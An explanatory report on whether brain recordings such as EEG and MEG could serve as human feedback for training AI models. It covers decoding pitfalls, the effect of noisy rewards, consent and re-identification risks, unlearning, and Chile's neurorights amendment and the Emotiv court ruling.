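Most experiments on preference ask people to press a button, and brain activity over the motor areas starts to change a second or more before a voluntary movement. If people press one button for "satisfied" and another for "unsatisfied", a decoder may learn which finger they are about to move. The EEG image interface's recording window ended 0.3 seconds before the press, so it could have included some of this preparation. A simple precaution would be to swap the buttons at random and show people which is which only after the recording window has closed.

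In a rare comparison, the arm-brace contest had the volunteer squeeze a ball after noticing an error in half of the live trials and do nothing in the other half. The winning software found six of ten errors in each condition. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one person.

### When noise does as well as EEG

Several research groups have reported translating EEG into sentences. Jo and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of model on random numbers. They used recordings of people reading, including the film-review data that Harada and Oseki used, and scored the output by how many of its words matched the original text. The model scored 39.3 with EEG and 39.7 with random numbers.

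The scores looked respectable because of a practice called teacher forcing. These models write one word at a time, and under teacher forcing the software supplies the correct previous word at each step, even if the model got it wrong. This makes the next word much easier to guess. Without teacher forcing, the scores fell to 13.7 with EEG and 14.2 with noise, and the models often began with "He was" regardless of the sentence.

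Zhang, Bao and colleagues found the same problem in eight models, then built a new dataset in which people recalled each sentence up to 16 times. On that dataset, EEG gave clearly better scores than noise. However, the noise scores they report for the new dataset match those for the old one to two decimal places in all eight models, so they may not have run the noise test on the new data.

Even a comparison with noise can miss a shortcut if the noise doesn't preserve the timing of the real data. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) examined an influential decoder for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with a helmet-like scanner. The decoder received a three-second recording for each word a person heard. Because these recordings overlapped, it could align them and infer how long each word lasted,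 which helps a great deal in distinguishing "the" from a longer word. It identified 22.3% of words from real MEG and 22.0% from synthetic signals with the same overlaps.

When the researchers decoded each word separately, accuracy fell to 9.5% with MEG and 5.8% with synthetic signals. So the recordings contained some information about the words, but much less than the original figure suggested.

### What 80% accuracy is worth

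Suppose an honest test gives a detector 80% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 80% of errors, and 80% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 80% of good actions. If a robot gets 10% of its actions wrong, then 1,000 actions will include 100 errors and set off 80 real alarms. The 900 good actions will set off 180 false ones:

80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 0.31

Only 31% of the alarms are real. ErrP experiments usually make 20% to 30% of actions wrong, and such frequent errors make the detector look more reliable. If 30% of actions were wrong, 63% of alarms would be real, but if the robot improved until only 1% of its actions were wrong, 4% of alarms would be real.

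Specificity, the ability to avoid false alarms, matters most when errors are rare. Iwane and colleagues' continuous decoder detected 68% of the rotations that people noticed and gave false alarms in about 5% of the trials where they noticed nothing. If 10% of trials contained errors, 58% of its alarms would be correct, although its balanced accuracy was only 81%.

One remedy is to take several readings. If five readings are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94% of the time:

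0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

Combining readings helps in practice. Jayalath and Parker Jones, who also used a language model, cut the error rate for words from 66% to 37% by combining five recordings of each word.

But errors are often correlated. Suppose the decoder always misreads 10% of answers, perhaps because they are good but surprising, and reads the rest correctly 89% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, but a vote of five readings is right only 89% of the time, and adding more readings could not raise that above 90%.

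For training, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Let the true reward r be +1 if a person approves and −1 if they disapprove, and suppose the decoder flips it at random with probability e. The average reward becomes:

(1 − e) × r + e × (−r) = (1 − 2e) × r

With e = 0.2, each answer's average reward shrinks to 60% of its true value. If 75% of people approve of one answer and 65% approve of another, their true average rewards are 0.5 and 0.3, and the decoded averages are 0.3 and 0.18. The better answer still scores higher, but developers would need about three times as many readings to be equally sure of it. As long as e is below 0.5, random flips slow learning without changing its result, which is why a cursor or robot arm can learn from a poor decoder.

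Now suppose the errors depend on the content. An original answer has 80% approval, but the decoder mistakes surprise for disapproval and misses 40% of those approvals. It therefore records 48% approval, for an average reward of −0.04. A conventional answer has 60% approval, and the decoder reads every reaction correctly, for an average reward of 0.2. Training would then favour the conventional answer, even though fewer people approve of it.

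If people see the two answers equally often, the decoder in this example is right 84% of the time. It is more accurate than the decoder that flips rewards at random, but it is a much worse training signal. A developer would need to know a decoder's accuracy for different kinds of answers, and studies of approval rarely report this.

### Reading language without surgery

Decoding language from brain activity has advanced much further than decoding approval. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues trained decoders for three people after each had listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. A language model generated possible next words, and an encoding model predicted how the person's brain would respond to each. The decoder kept the word sequences whose predicted responses best matched the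 scan. It often recovered the gist of a new story, though seldom the exact words.

The researchers also tested whether people could resist decoding. When participants silently named animals or told themselves a different story while listening, the decoder did much worse. Decoders trained on other people's data did barely better than chance. At the time, the method therefore needed the person's cooperation for both training and use.

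In 2025, Tang and Huth relaxed the first of these requirements. They trained decoders on some participants, then adapted the decoders to new people by matching both groups' brain responses to the same stories or silent films, which took about an hour of scanning. The decoded words were related in meaning to the story the new person was hearing, even when the researchers had matched responses using only silent films. The new person still had to lie in a scanner and pay attention.

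Approval may be harder to hide than language. Naming animals works against language decoding because it occupies the brain's language areas. Error-related potentials (ErrPs) are involuntary, so to suppress them a person might have to avoid noticing the error at all.

Typing decoders are designed to reproduce the exact text a person types. For the first version of Meta's Brain2Qwerty, described in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), 35 volunteers typed sentences from memory. The system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Of the two, an annotator could wear only EEG at a desk. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (June 2026) introduced a second version, trained on data from nine people who had each typed for ten hours in a MEG scanner. It identified 61% of words correctly on average and 78% for the best participant. Accuracy was still improving as the researchers added data.

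A good part of that performance comes from a language model. *Myovox* (2026) reports that Brain2Qwerty's brain decoder alone gets 55% of words wrong, and that adding a fine-tuned language model reduces this to 39%. The system also learns from people typing, and The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that its intended users cannot type.

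Approval is harder to label than typing, although it looks like a simpler target because it may be only yes or no. When a person types, researchers know exactly which key the person pressed and when, and they get several labels a second. For approval, they get one rating per answer, and that rating may be wrong.

Context also helps less in decoding approval than in decoding text. A language model can correct a misread letter because most strings of letters are not words. The nearest equivalent for approval is a reward model, but using one to correct uncertain brain readings would mostly reproduce its own predictions.

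### What implants would add

Implanted electrodes avoid the blurring caused by the skull. Adeika and Osuagwu cite systems that decode the attempted speech of people with paralysis at 62 to 78 words a minute, with vocabularies of up to 125,000 words. *Text Without Typing*, an article on Brain2Qwerty, reports error rates below 10% for the best implants.

Brain implants require surgery, so they are not a realistic source of mass feedback today. Surgeons implant them in a small number of people, mostly in research on restoring communication, and rating chatbots would not justify the risk. Speech implants record what a person is trying to say, which is different from what the person likes. Someone who uses one can give an opinion of an answer in words, so a developer would not need a separate decoder of approval to learn it.

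## Can people give meaningful consent to training on signals they do not control?

People can give meaningful consent if the use is narrow and settled in advance. Someone who wears an EEG cap while rating answers can reasonably agree to let software turn each brain response into a score and then delete the recording. Meaningful consent is much harder if a company wants to keep the recording and use it to train whatever it likes, because nobody knows what future software will be able to detect in it.

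Consent normally requires that people understand what they are agreeing to, agree freely, agree to a particular use, and can later change their minds. These conditions are all harder to meet with brain data, and some companies have made little effort to meet them. At least one headband maker trained an AI model on its customers' EEG before disclosing the practice in its privacy policy.

### Deciding once, in advance

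A person who rates a chatbot's answers decides what to reveal with each rating. They can skip a question, soften a harsh rating, or hide that they found an offensive joke funny. An error-related potential (ErrP) appears whether or not the person wants to report the error, and the software receives it before they can withhold it.

Lack of control over a signal doesn't rule out consent. People can agree to a blood test even though they don't control their cholesterol. But they have to make the whole decision before recording starts. An annotator who finds a question too personal can leave it blank on a form, but a headset will have recorded their reaction by the time they have read the question.

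Developers could restore some control by showing annotators each decoded score and letting them delete it. But checking every score would take about as much work as giving a rating, and saving that work is one of the main reasons for using brain data.

### What a recording may reveal later

Donoso expects brain recordings to become more useful for training as neuroscientists discover new signals, which developers could then look for in old datasets. He calls these signals "retroactively unlocked" and presents this as an advantage of his strategy. It is an advantage for developers, but it also means that the consent form described only part of what the person in the scanner was giving away, and even a careful researcher could not have listed the rest. *Privacy for Personal Neuroinformatics* (2014) had already warned that access to raw EEG would lead to findings very different from what people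 originally anticipated.

Health is the most obvious concern. In *Protecting Neural Data Privacy*, Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste (2024) write that consumer headsets can diagnose anxiety, stroke, epilepsy, sleep disorders and mild cognitive impairment. All three are affiliated with the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for laws on brain data. Their claim is more convincing for some conditions than for others. Neurologists routinely use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, but even the best entry in the 2025 NeurIPS competition could predict very little about young people's mental health.

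Still, consent has to cover whatever software can infer from a recording for as long as the recording exists. Researchers are already testing a model that derives a general brain health score from sleep EEG (Xi, 2026, *Deep learning model demonstrates potential to generate an interpretable brain health biomarker*). If an annotator agrees to share their opinion of a chatbot through a brain recording, software might find an early sign of dementia in that recording ten years later.

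Software can also use brain activity to infer personal details unrelated to the task. In *NeuroPriv* (2026), Gomasta and Chhaglani classified people's cognitive state with a balanced accuracy of 79%, using compact summaries of EEG rather than the raw signal. The same summaries revealed gender with 86% accuracy, age group with 79% and identity with 69%.

Even if the person wearing the headset consents, a recording can contain information about someone else who hasn't. In *BrainPhone* (2026), software used a listener's EEG to tell whether the voice they were hearing was male or female, and was right 93% of the time.

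### Recognising people from brain data

Companies often promise to remove names from recordings. Whether that protects people depends on what other recordings an attacker has. An attacker can fairly easily match two recordings from the same person, but usually needs one with a name attached to identify that person.

In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) rated how likely 34 kinds of brain data are to identify a person or single them out. They classed only unaltered structural scans of the head as identifiable. They classed another 20 kinds as distinctive, meaning that the data could single a person out but offered no obvious way to name them. They rated the remaining 13 as unlikely to do either.

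| Type of data | Naming the person | Singling the person out |
|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI or CT scan, face included | 4 | 5 |
| Raw fMRI | 2 | 3 |
| fMRI connectivity (which regions are active together) | 2 | 4 |
| Raw EEG | 2 | 3 |
| EEG power spectrum (the strength of each rhythm) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Event-related potentials | 1 | 3 |
| fNIRS time series | 2 | 2 |

Some of these scores are hard to reconcile. Raw EEG scored as less distinctive than its power spectrum, but anyone with the raw recording can calculate the spectrum, so the recording must be at least as distinctive. The lower score may reflect the extra effort required, but standard software can do most of the calculation. The raters are also mostly brain-imaging researchers, who benefit when data is easy to share.

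Recent EEG experiments suggest that people are easier to identify than a score of 3 implies. In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) trained software on one session from each person and tested it on another. The best method identified the person from a single trial 90.8% of the time in both a group of nine and a group of 54, where guessing would succeed 11% and 2% of the time, respectively. When the researchers combined all of a person's trials, they matched everyone in the smaller group and about 49 of the 54 in the larger one.

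Software can identify people from their brain activity even if it wasn't designed to. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) tested a model trained for another task and found that its internal features identified which of 15 people an EEG recording came from 48% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. Here too, the test recordings came from separate sessions.

Identifying a person from their EEG is much harder in a large population. *NeuroShield* (2026) describes a model that checks whether EEG belongs to a particular person. Even after fine-tuning, the model's error rate was about 8% on one dataset and 15% on another that was recorded with a consumer headset. At an error rate of 8%, comparing one recording with those of a million other people would produce about 80,000 false matches.

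To re-identify people in a stolen dataset from their brain signals, an attacker would need named recordings to compare them with. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) overlooks this when it argues that usernames and demographic records are unnecessary because the signals themselves carry identity. Few named recordings are publicly available, as Pernet and colleagues point out. But an AI company with 50 annotators would have a short list of names and could easily have a labelled calibration session for each person, so removing names from the dataset would do little to protect annotators from their employer.

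With fMRI, the participant's face is a bigger privacy risk than their brain activity. Researchers usually take a structural scan in the same session, and software can reconstruct the face from it. Pernet and colleagues cite a study of 182 people in which commercial face-recognition systems matched 92% to 98% of these reconstructions to the right photograph. Removing the face from the scan makes matching much harder. In another study they cite, the success rate after removal was 9.6% with 157 candidates and 0.03% with 865,000.

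The details stored alongside a brain recording can sometimes identify the person. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) examined eight public datasets containing 3,662 people and found only two whose combination of recorded characteristics could have identified them. The dataset's owners could fix this by editing a table, which isn't possible with a distinctive brain rhythm.

### The readers in the Zurich corpus

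Many experiments that train AI on brain data reuse recordings made for other purposes. The robot arm at Korea University learned from an existing EEG dataset, and the fMRI work on speech and logic used public scans. This saves money and spares new volunteers, but the people recorded did not choose the new purpose.

In the 2025 film-review experiment, for example, Harada and Oseki trained a language model on preferences inferred from the Zurich corpus, which dates from 2018. They acknowledge that the data "was not originally intended for reinforcement learning". Nobody could have described the experiment to the corpus participants, since its training method, DPO, did not exist until 2023.

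Whether the participants agreed to this kind of use depends on how broadly their consent form was worded. The form would cover the 2025 experiment if it allowed the recordings to be reused for research, but not if it only allowed a study of how people read. Even with the broader wording, participants would have consented to a category of uses they could not picture.

In this case it probably doesn't matter much, because few people would mind having helped GPT-2 write positive film reviews. But the same recordings could help a company build a decoder for monitoring its staff, and someone who was happy to help linguists might reasonably object to that. Broad consent works best when an ethics committee reviews each new project, but people who download public data can easily skip that review.

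The participants in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* were better placed to give meaningful consent, because they compared AI answers for a dataset meant for training AI on human preferences, and the researchers could explain that use to them. However, the researchers have released the dataset publicly, which limits their control over what others do with it.

Brain data could also be reused well beyond research. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) covers a UN report warning that recordings from gaming or wellness devices could become evidence in court. It is hard to see how someone buying a meditation headband could have meaningfully agreed to that.

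### What consumer companies tell their customers

In April 2024, the Neurorights Foundation published *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a review of 30 companies that sell brain-recording devices to the public. Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) read the privacy policies and user agreements and wrote to the companies with questions, but only 11 replied.

| What the company's documents say | Companies (of 30) |
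|---|---|
| Mention neural data explicitly | 13 |
| Promise meaningful notice of changes to data practices | 10 |
| Mention limiting the amount of data collected | 4 |
| Let customers withdraw consent in at least some circumstances | 16 |
| Give customers a right to delete data | 14 |
| Offer both withdrawal and deletion | 12 |
| Mention removing identifying information | 17 |

Seventeen companies mention removing identifying information, but none explains how difficult this is with brain data. Eight companies had no public privacy policy for their device, so customers could not read one before buying.

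Some of the review's headline figures are less well supported. Genser and colleagues conclude that 29 of the 30 companies can share data with third parties, but only 20 say so. The other nine have unclear policies, which the reviewers treat as permission. The review also covers only what companies write, not what they do. A company with a vague policy might never share any data, but its customers would have no way of knowing.

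A November 2026 investigation by Science and the Pulitzer Center found that consumer companies had accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. Several were using it to develop brain foundation models, which are large models trained on recordings from many people, and had not initially stated this explicitly in their privacy policies.

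One of them was Interaxon, the Canadian company that makes the Muse headband. It trained a model on about 50,000 hours of recordings from Muse users, according to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026). That is roughly 20 times the amount used to train LaBraM, a well-known academic EEG foundation model. *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training and revised its policy after journalists asked questions.

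The new policy can inform future customers, but people whose recordings the company had already used still never consented to that use. A revised policy also does little for existing customers who never read it. Disputes over what data headset makers may keep have already reached the courts, most prominently in a Chilean case against Emotiv.

### Annotators, employees and patients

If developers adopt Donoso's proposal to record people's brain activity while they rate answers, most of the data will probably come from paid annotators. Paid annotators can give meaningful consent, as paid research volunteers can, but it depends on whether they can refuse the headset and still do the same work for the same rate. If refusing means losing the job, people who need the money have little choice.

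Annotators would also have to worry about being monitored. Donoso wants to measure hesitation and effort because they could improve training, but an employer could use the same signals to find out who is tired or bored. Annotators can hide boredom from a supervisor more easily than from an EEG headset. A contract could forbid using the recordings to assess performance, and sending the recordings to a separate organisation would make that promise more believable.

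Other employees face a similar problem, and they have even less reason to take part because training AI isn't their job. Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out* warns that consumer headbands often pick up muscle activity or sit too far from the brain region they are supposed to measure, so an employer could discipline someone over a misread signal. Some US legislators have proposed limits on brain monitoring at work.

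Patients can have more to lose by refusing. A person with advanced ALS might depend on an EEG device to communicate. If the manufacturer makes AI training a condition of using the device, refusing could mean losing the ability to speak to their family. The manufacturer needs some of the patient's data to calibrate the device for them, but it can provide the device without using that data to train products for other people. It should ask for permission for that training separately and provide the same device whatever the answer.

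Many patients may want to consent, since recordings from people who cannot move are scarce and could help others in the same position. But some would have to consent through the device that decodes their brain activity. If it decodes yes and no with 80% accuracy, it will get one answer in five wrong, so researchers should ask several times and vary the wording.

Volunteers in brain-implant trials have begun to set out their own terms. In November 2026, a group led by Ian Burkhart published guidelines urging researchers to compensate volunteers, protect their brain data and maintain implants after trials end, according to Newsroom America. Maintenance matters for consent because a patient who fears losing support for an implant is less free to refuse new uses of the data.

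### What deleting a recording can undo

If one of the Zurich readers withdrew today, the corpus's owners could delete that person's files. This is worth doing because nobody could then search those copies for new signals, which limits the damage from future discoveries. But other researchers have already downloaded the corpus, and deleting the owners' files would not remove their copies.

Withdrawing also wouldn't change any trained model. The reader's EEG helped set the weights of Harada and Oseki's decoder, the decoder labelled thousands of pairs of sentences, and training on those labels changed GPT-2. To remove the reader's influence completely, the researchers would have to retrain the decoder without that person's data, relabel the pairs and retrain GPT-2. That is feasible for a small experiment, but a company with a large language model and thousands of annotators could not afford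 to retrain it every time someone withdrew.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of a person's data with less computation than retraining the whole model. In one approach, which must be planned before training, developers divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' outputs. When someone withdraws, developers retrain only the model that used that person's data, this time without it. This removes the data's influence, but the combined system is often less accurate than one model trained on everything.

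The alternative is to adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. This takes less computation but is hard to verify. A little further training has often brought back material that seemed to have been removed from language models. Verification would be even harder for brain-derived rewards. Developers can check for a deleted paragraph by prompting the model to reproduce it, but one person's reactions may have only made the model's responses slightly more cheerful.

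For the same reason, a model trained only on decoded preferences probably reveals very little about any one person's brain. GPT-2 never received the EEG, only a list of which sentence in each pair had won. The decoder is a greater privacy risk, as are any embeddings a company keeps, which are the lists of numbers that a foundation model computes from each stretch of EEG.

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, examined embeddings from three EEG foundation models. A simple decoder could recover some information about the power spectrum of the original EEG, even for people whose data it had not been trained on. The power spectrum is one of the most distinctive features in Pernet and colleagues' ratings. With reference recordings from the same people, Tai could also link embeddings to individuals. Adding noise made linking them harder, but some information about the spectrum remained.

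Tai did not find that anyone could reconstruct the original recording from the embeddings. Attempts to identify which recordings had trained a small classifier had limited success, scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So embeddings are safer than raw EEG, but a company that deletes the recordings and keeps the embeddings still holds personal data.

The most honest promise a developer can make is probably that people can withdraw completely until training starts. After that, the developer would delete their recordings and embeddings and not use them in future models, but the existing model would stay as it is. The developer would tell people about this limit from the start.

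### Would collecting less solve the problem?

Discarding the raw EEG would solve a good part of the consent problem. A system that uses error-related potentials (ErrPs) needs only one probability for each action. If the software computes that number and immediately deletes the EEG, nobody can later search the recording for early signs of dementia. The remaining scores could still be sensitive, since a list of someone's reactions to political or sexual content reveals a lot about them. But annotators can understand that risk, because ordinary ratings carry it too.

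If developers kept only the scores, they couldn't improve the decoder later or check whether it had misclassified surprise as disapproval. They could instead keep full recordings from a small group who agreed to it, and only scores from everyone else.

When a developer needs more than one number, software can remove some of the personal information. Gomasta and Chhaglani trained a version of their EEG summaries to hide personal details. Accuracy on the cognitive task fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%, while accuracy in predicting gender fell from 86% to 56% and identity from 69% to 21%. Muhaimin and Nagarajan's method reduced identification from 90.8% to 15.6% in the smaller group and 9.9% in the larger one, but it also lowered accuracy in decoding imagined movements by 7 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

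These are large improvements, but 9.9% is still about five times what guessing would achieve in the larger group, and an attacker might find a method that the researchers didn't test. The defences also target only known risks. Nobody can train software to hide a disease marker that neuroscientists haven't yet discovered, so discarding data is safer than disguising it.

Processing the signal on the headset or the user's own computer would keep the raw EEG away from the company. Some systems also train part of the model on each person's device and send back only changes to the weights. Pernet and colleagues warn that these updates can leak information too. Users would also have to trust that the software does what the company says, though outside inspectors could help check this.

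Dynamic consent handles unforeseen uses by asking people again whenever a new one comes up, usually through a website or an app. It would have suited the Zurich corpus, where a short message could have explained the 2025 experiment. But researchers have to keep contact details, which conflicts with removing names, and people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. Researchers should treat a missing reply as a refusal.

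Some researchers doubt that brain data deserves special treatment. Pernet and colleagues argue that, faces aside, sharing it is in theory no riskier than the behavioural profiling digital companies already do with clicks, scrolling and typing rhythms. People don't fully control these behaviours either. Online workers' mouse movements revealed something about their preferences, and few people think about what they reveal when they move a mouse. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data isn't enough to protect the privacy of the mind.

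This is a good argument for protecting other involuntary signals, but a poor one for relaxing the rules on brain data. Most people accept online tracking by clicking a button to make a banner disappear, which is a weak form of consent. Brain recording also requires someone to put on a device, which gives the developer an obvious moment to ask for consent, and the raw signal is more likely than a record of mouse movements to contain medical information that nobody can read yet.

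## What do Chile's neurorights protect?

Chile's constitution protects brain activity and the information that comes from it, but only in general terms. It leaves the details to Congress, which has not passed a law specifying them. The most concrete protection so far comes from a Supreme Court case about an EEG headset. The court ordered the manufacturer to delete one customer's data and held that customers do not agree to scientific research merely by accepting a product's terms (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023). It did not consider whether a model trained on such data would have to change.

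A general data protection law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but in November Congress voted to postpone it to October 2027.

### Where the idea came from

Two groups of researchers started the current debate in 2017. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights in response to neurotechnology. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, published ethical priorities with a large group of colleagues. These priorities developed into the five rights that the Neurorights Foundation promotes.

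| Right | What it would protect | Ienca and Andorno | Neurorights Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Brain data against access or use without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Identity, or psychological continuity | A person's sense of self against outside alteration | Yes | Yes |
| Cognitive liberty | The choice to use or refuse neurotechnology | Yes | No |
| Mental integrity | The mind against harmful interference | Yes | No |
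| Free will | Decisions against manipulation by neurotechnology | No | Yes |
| Fair access to mental augmentation | Equal access to devices that improve mental abilities | No | Yes |
| Protection from bias | People against discrimination by algorithms that use brain data | No | Yes |

Mental privacy matters most when developers collect brain data for training, while mental integrity and free will relate more to how the trained system later affects people.

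The idea reached Chile through Yuste, who worked there with Guido Girardi, a doctor and former president of the Senate, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*. In October 2020 Girardi and four other senators proposed a constitutional amendment, and a companion bill was to provide the detailed rules.

### The amendment and the missing law

The amendment, published as the Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), adds two sentences to the article that guarantees physical and psychological integrity. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. The second requires the legislature to regulate how science and technology may be used on people, and to give special protection to brain activity and "the information coming from it". The amendment does not mention consent or deletion, or name a regulator.

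The phrase about information is so broad that, taken literally, it covers a mouse click, since, as Donoso points out, voluntary actions originate in the brain. The senators were presumably thinking of sensors, but the wording does not settle how far it protects the scores or profiles that software derives from a recording. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* identifies this as the main unanswered question in Chilean law.

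According to *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021), the 2021 version of the companion bill, Boletín 13.828-19, contained definitions, outright prohibitions and limits on what a person's consent can authorise. Such limits could prevent developers from using brain data in some ways even when the person agrees. As first introduced, the bill would also have applied the law on organ donation to neural data. That law forbids payment, so the bill might have stopped companies from paying annotators for their EEG.

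Five years after the amendment, Chile has no statute that implements it. The Senate has passed the bill, but the Chamber of Deputies has not. In April 2026 a Chamber committee was still hearing presentations on the bill and had scheduled a session with experts including Yuste.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

Emotiv, a San Francisco company, sells the Insight, a wireless headband that records EEG. Girardi ordered one from the company's website and received it on 21 March 2022. To record his brain activity, he had to open an Emotiv cloud account and accept the company's terms, then install a program and accept terms again. He chose the free licence, so Emotiv's cloud stored all of his brain data and he could not export or import recordings without paying.

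Girardi went to court using a *recurso de protección*, a fast procedure for people who believe someone is violating their constitutional rights. He said Emotiv had exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and the sale or reuse of his data without permission. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after customers closed their accounts. He asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling the Insight in Chile until it did, and delete his data.

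Emotiv replied that he had given express consent, could have withdrawn it at any time and had never asked to. It described the risks as hypothetical and common to any online service. It said that its research used only anonymised data, encrypted and stored separately from customers' personal details. Chile's existing data law treats information that nobody can link to a person as statistical data, and Emotiv took this to mean that the law did not apply.

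The Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023. It held that Emotiv had not obtained express consent for research, a step that should have come before anonymisation. The court did not examine whether the anonymisation worked.

The court took this requirement from Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on scientific research involving human beings. Under that statute, participants must know the purpose, benefits and risks of a study, sign a record of consent, and be free to withdraw without penalty. Researchers must ask again if the terms of the study change, unless an ethics committee considers the change minor. The court added that a company cannot infer this consent from other things a customer agreed to when buying a device. The consent must be specific and state what the research is for.

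By this standard, Interaxon would have had a serious problem in Chile even though it removed names from its customers' EEG data before training on it, because the court did not accept anonymisation as a substitute for consent. Interaxon could still argue that developing a product is not scientific research, and the court did not explain how to distinguish the two. Garcés Ramírez's article on the ruling, *Protección de datos neuronales*, notes that the court's treatment of consent contained innovations and omissions that drew criticism.

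### What the court ordered

The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy. Stanford Law School, relying on the judiciary's official summary, describes the violation as the storage and sale of his brain data. The judgment itself bases the violation more narrowly on Emotiv selling the Insight without all the necessary authorisations and before the health authority had evaluated it. Chile's customs service had told the court that the device needed a certificate and that the service could not find one.

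The court ordered the customs service and the Public Health Institute to assess the Insight, so that its sale, its use and the handling of its data would comply with the law. It also ordered Emotiv to delete everything stored in its cloud or portals in connection with Girardi's use of the device. It did not grant his other two requests, a new privacy policy and a halt to sales.

The assessment achieved little, because in 2024 the Public Health Institute concluded that the Insight was not a medical device. Its reason was that Emotiv presented the product for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The court had written that an authority should examine such products before anyone sells them in Chile, but the institute it turned to decided that this one was outside its ordinary powers.

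### Would a trained model have to change?

The deletion order clearly covers Girardi's recordings. It probably also covers any scores or embeddings that Emotiv stored under his account, since these are information connected with his use of the headset, though Stanford Law School considers the legal position of scores and profiles unsettled.

The order less clearly covers a model's weights, which reflect recordings from many people at once. The judgment does not mention trained models. If Emotiv had trained one partly on Girardi's EEG, it could apparently have deleted his files and kept the model. Girardi might have argued that the weights are also information from brain activity. But the amendment only tells the legislature to protect such information, and does not provide a remedy when a company has already trained a model on it.

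The order is also hard to apply to data that a company has anonymised. Emotiv could delete Girardi's research recordings only if it could still tell which were his, in which case they were not anonymous. The court did not address this problem, which any developer who removes names before training would also face.

The ruling is therefore more useful before training than afterwards. It gives people a good argument that a company must ask them specifically about research, but it does not set out what the company must do if it failed to ask. It also binds only the parties, so another Chilean customer would have to go to court separately.

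### The postponed data protection law

Law 21.719 rewrites Chile's general data protection law and creates an agency to enforce it. The agency should have been operating by 1 June 2026, but in August it still did not exist and associations of large companies were asking for a delay (Marusic, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, 2026). The government proposed postponing the law by a year. The Senate voted 33 to 6 to postpone it until 15 October 2027 (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*, 2026). The Chamber approved the postponement in November, leaving it ready to become law (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026).

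The proposal did not change companies' eventual duties, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024) sets out those duties. Unlike Colorado's privacy statute, the law does not name neural data in its definition of sensitive data. The definition does include health data, biometric data, political affiliation, sexual orientation and a person's "human biological profile". The law's examples of a biological profile are genetic, proteomic and metabolic data, according to the International Bar Association's *Chile’s new data protection law and its effects on health data privacy*.

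The law may therefore treat EEG recordings differently depending on what they reveal. A recording made to diagnose epilepsy is health data, and decoded reactions to political speeches could reveal someone's ideology. If an annotator wears a headset while comparing two recipes, the recording might count only as ordinary personal data, unless a court accepts that any EEG contains information about health.

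Ordinary personal data would still have considerable protection:

- Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous.
- A company that wants to use data for a new purpose generally needs fresh consent, unless the purpose is compatible with the original one, fits within a contract with the person or has another basis in law.
- Foreign companies must comply if they offer goods or services to people in Chile, so the law would apply to Emotiv.
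- Anonymised data falls outside the law, but only if the anonymisation is irreversible. Removing names would probably not be enough if the company kept labelled recordings of the same people.

The right to deletion lets people have their data deleted after they withdraw consent, unless a company needs the data for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, or for research in the public interest. A headset company could cite this exception to defend keeping the kind of research data that Girardi complained about. Law 20.120 would still require consent for the research itself, and the courts would have to decide how the two laws fit together. The article on deletion covers personal data and does not mention trained models.

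Until the agency is working, enforcement falls mainly to the civil courts, while the consumer service SERNAC supervises data protection in consumer cases, according to Magliona, Reyes and Lisoni (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. People can also bring a constitutional action, as Girardi did. The agency will be able to impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, according to ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva ley de protección de datos personales* (2025). The UTM is a Chilean tax unit adjusted for inflation, and 20,000 UTM is well over a million US dollars.

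### Do the new rights add anything?

Critics argue that neurorights mostly repeat rights that people already have. Chile's constitution already protected psychological integrity and privacy before 2021. Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that none of the Neurorights Foundation's proposals met the usual criteria for a new human right, and that adding weak rights could devalue the others. Some of the criticism comes from Chile. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, takes a critical look at the amendment, the bill and the Emotiv ruling.

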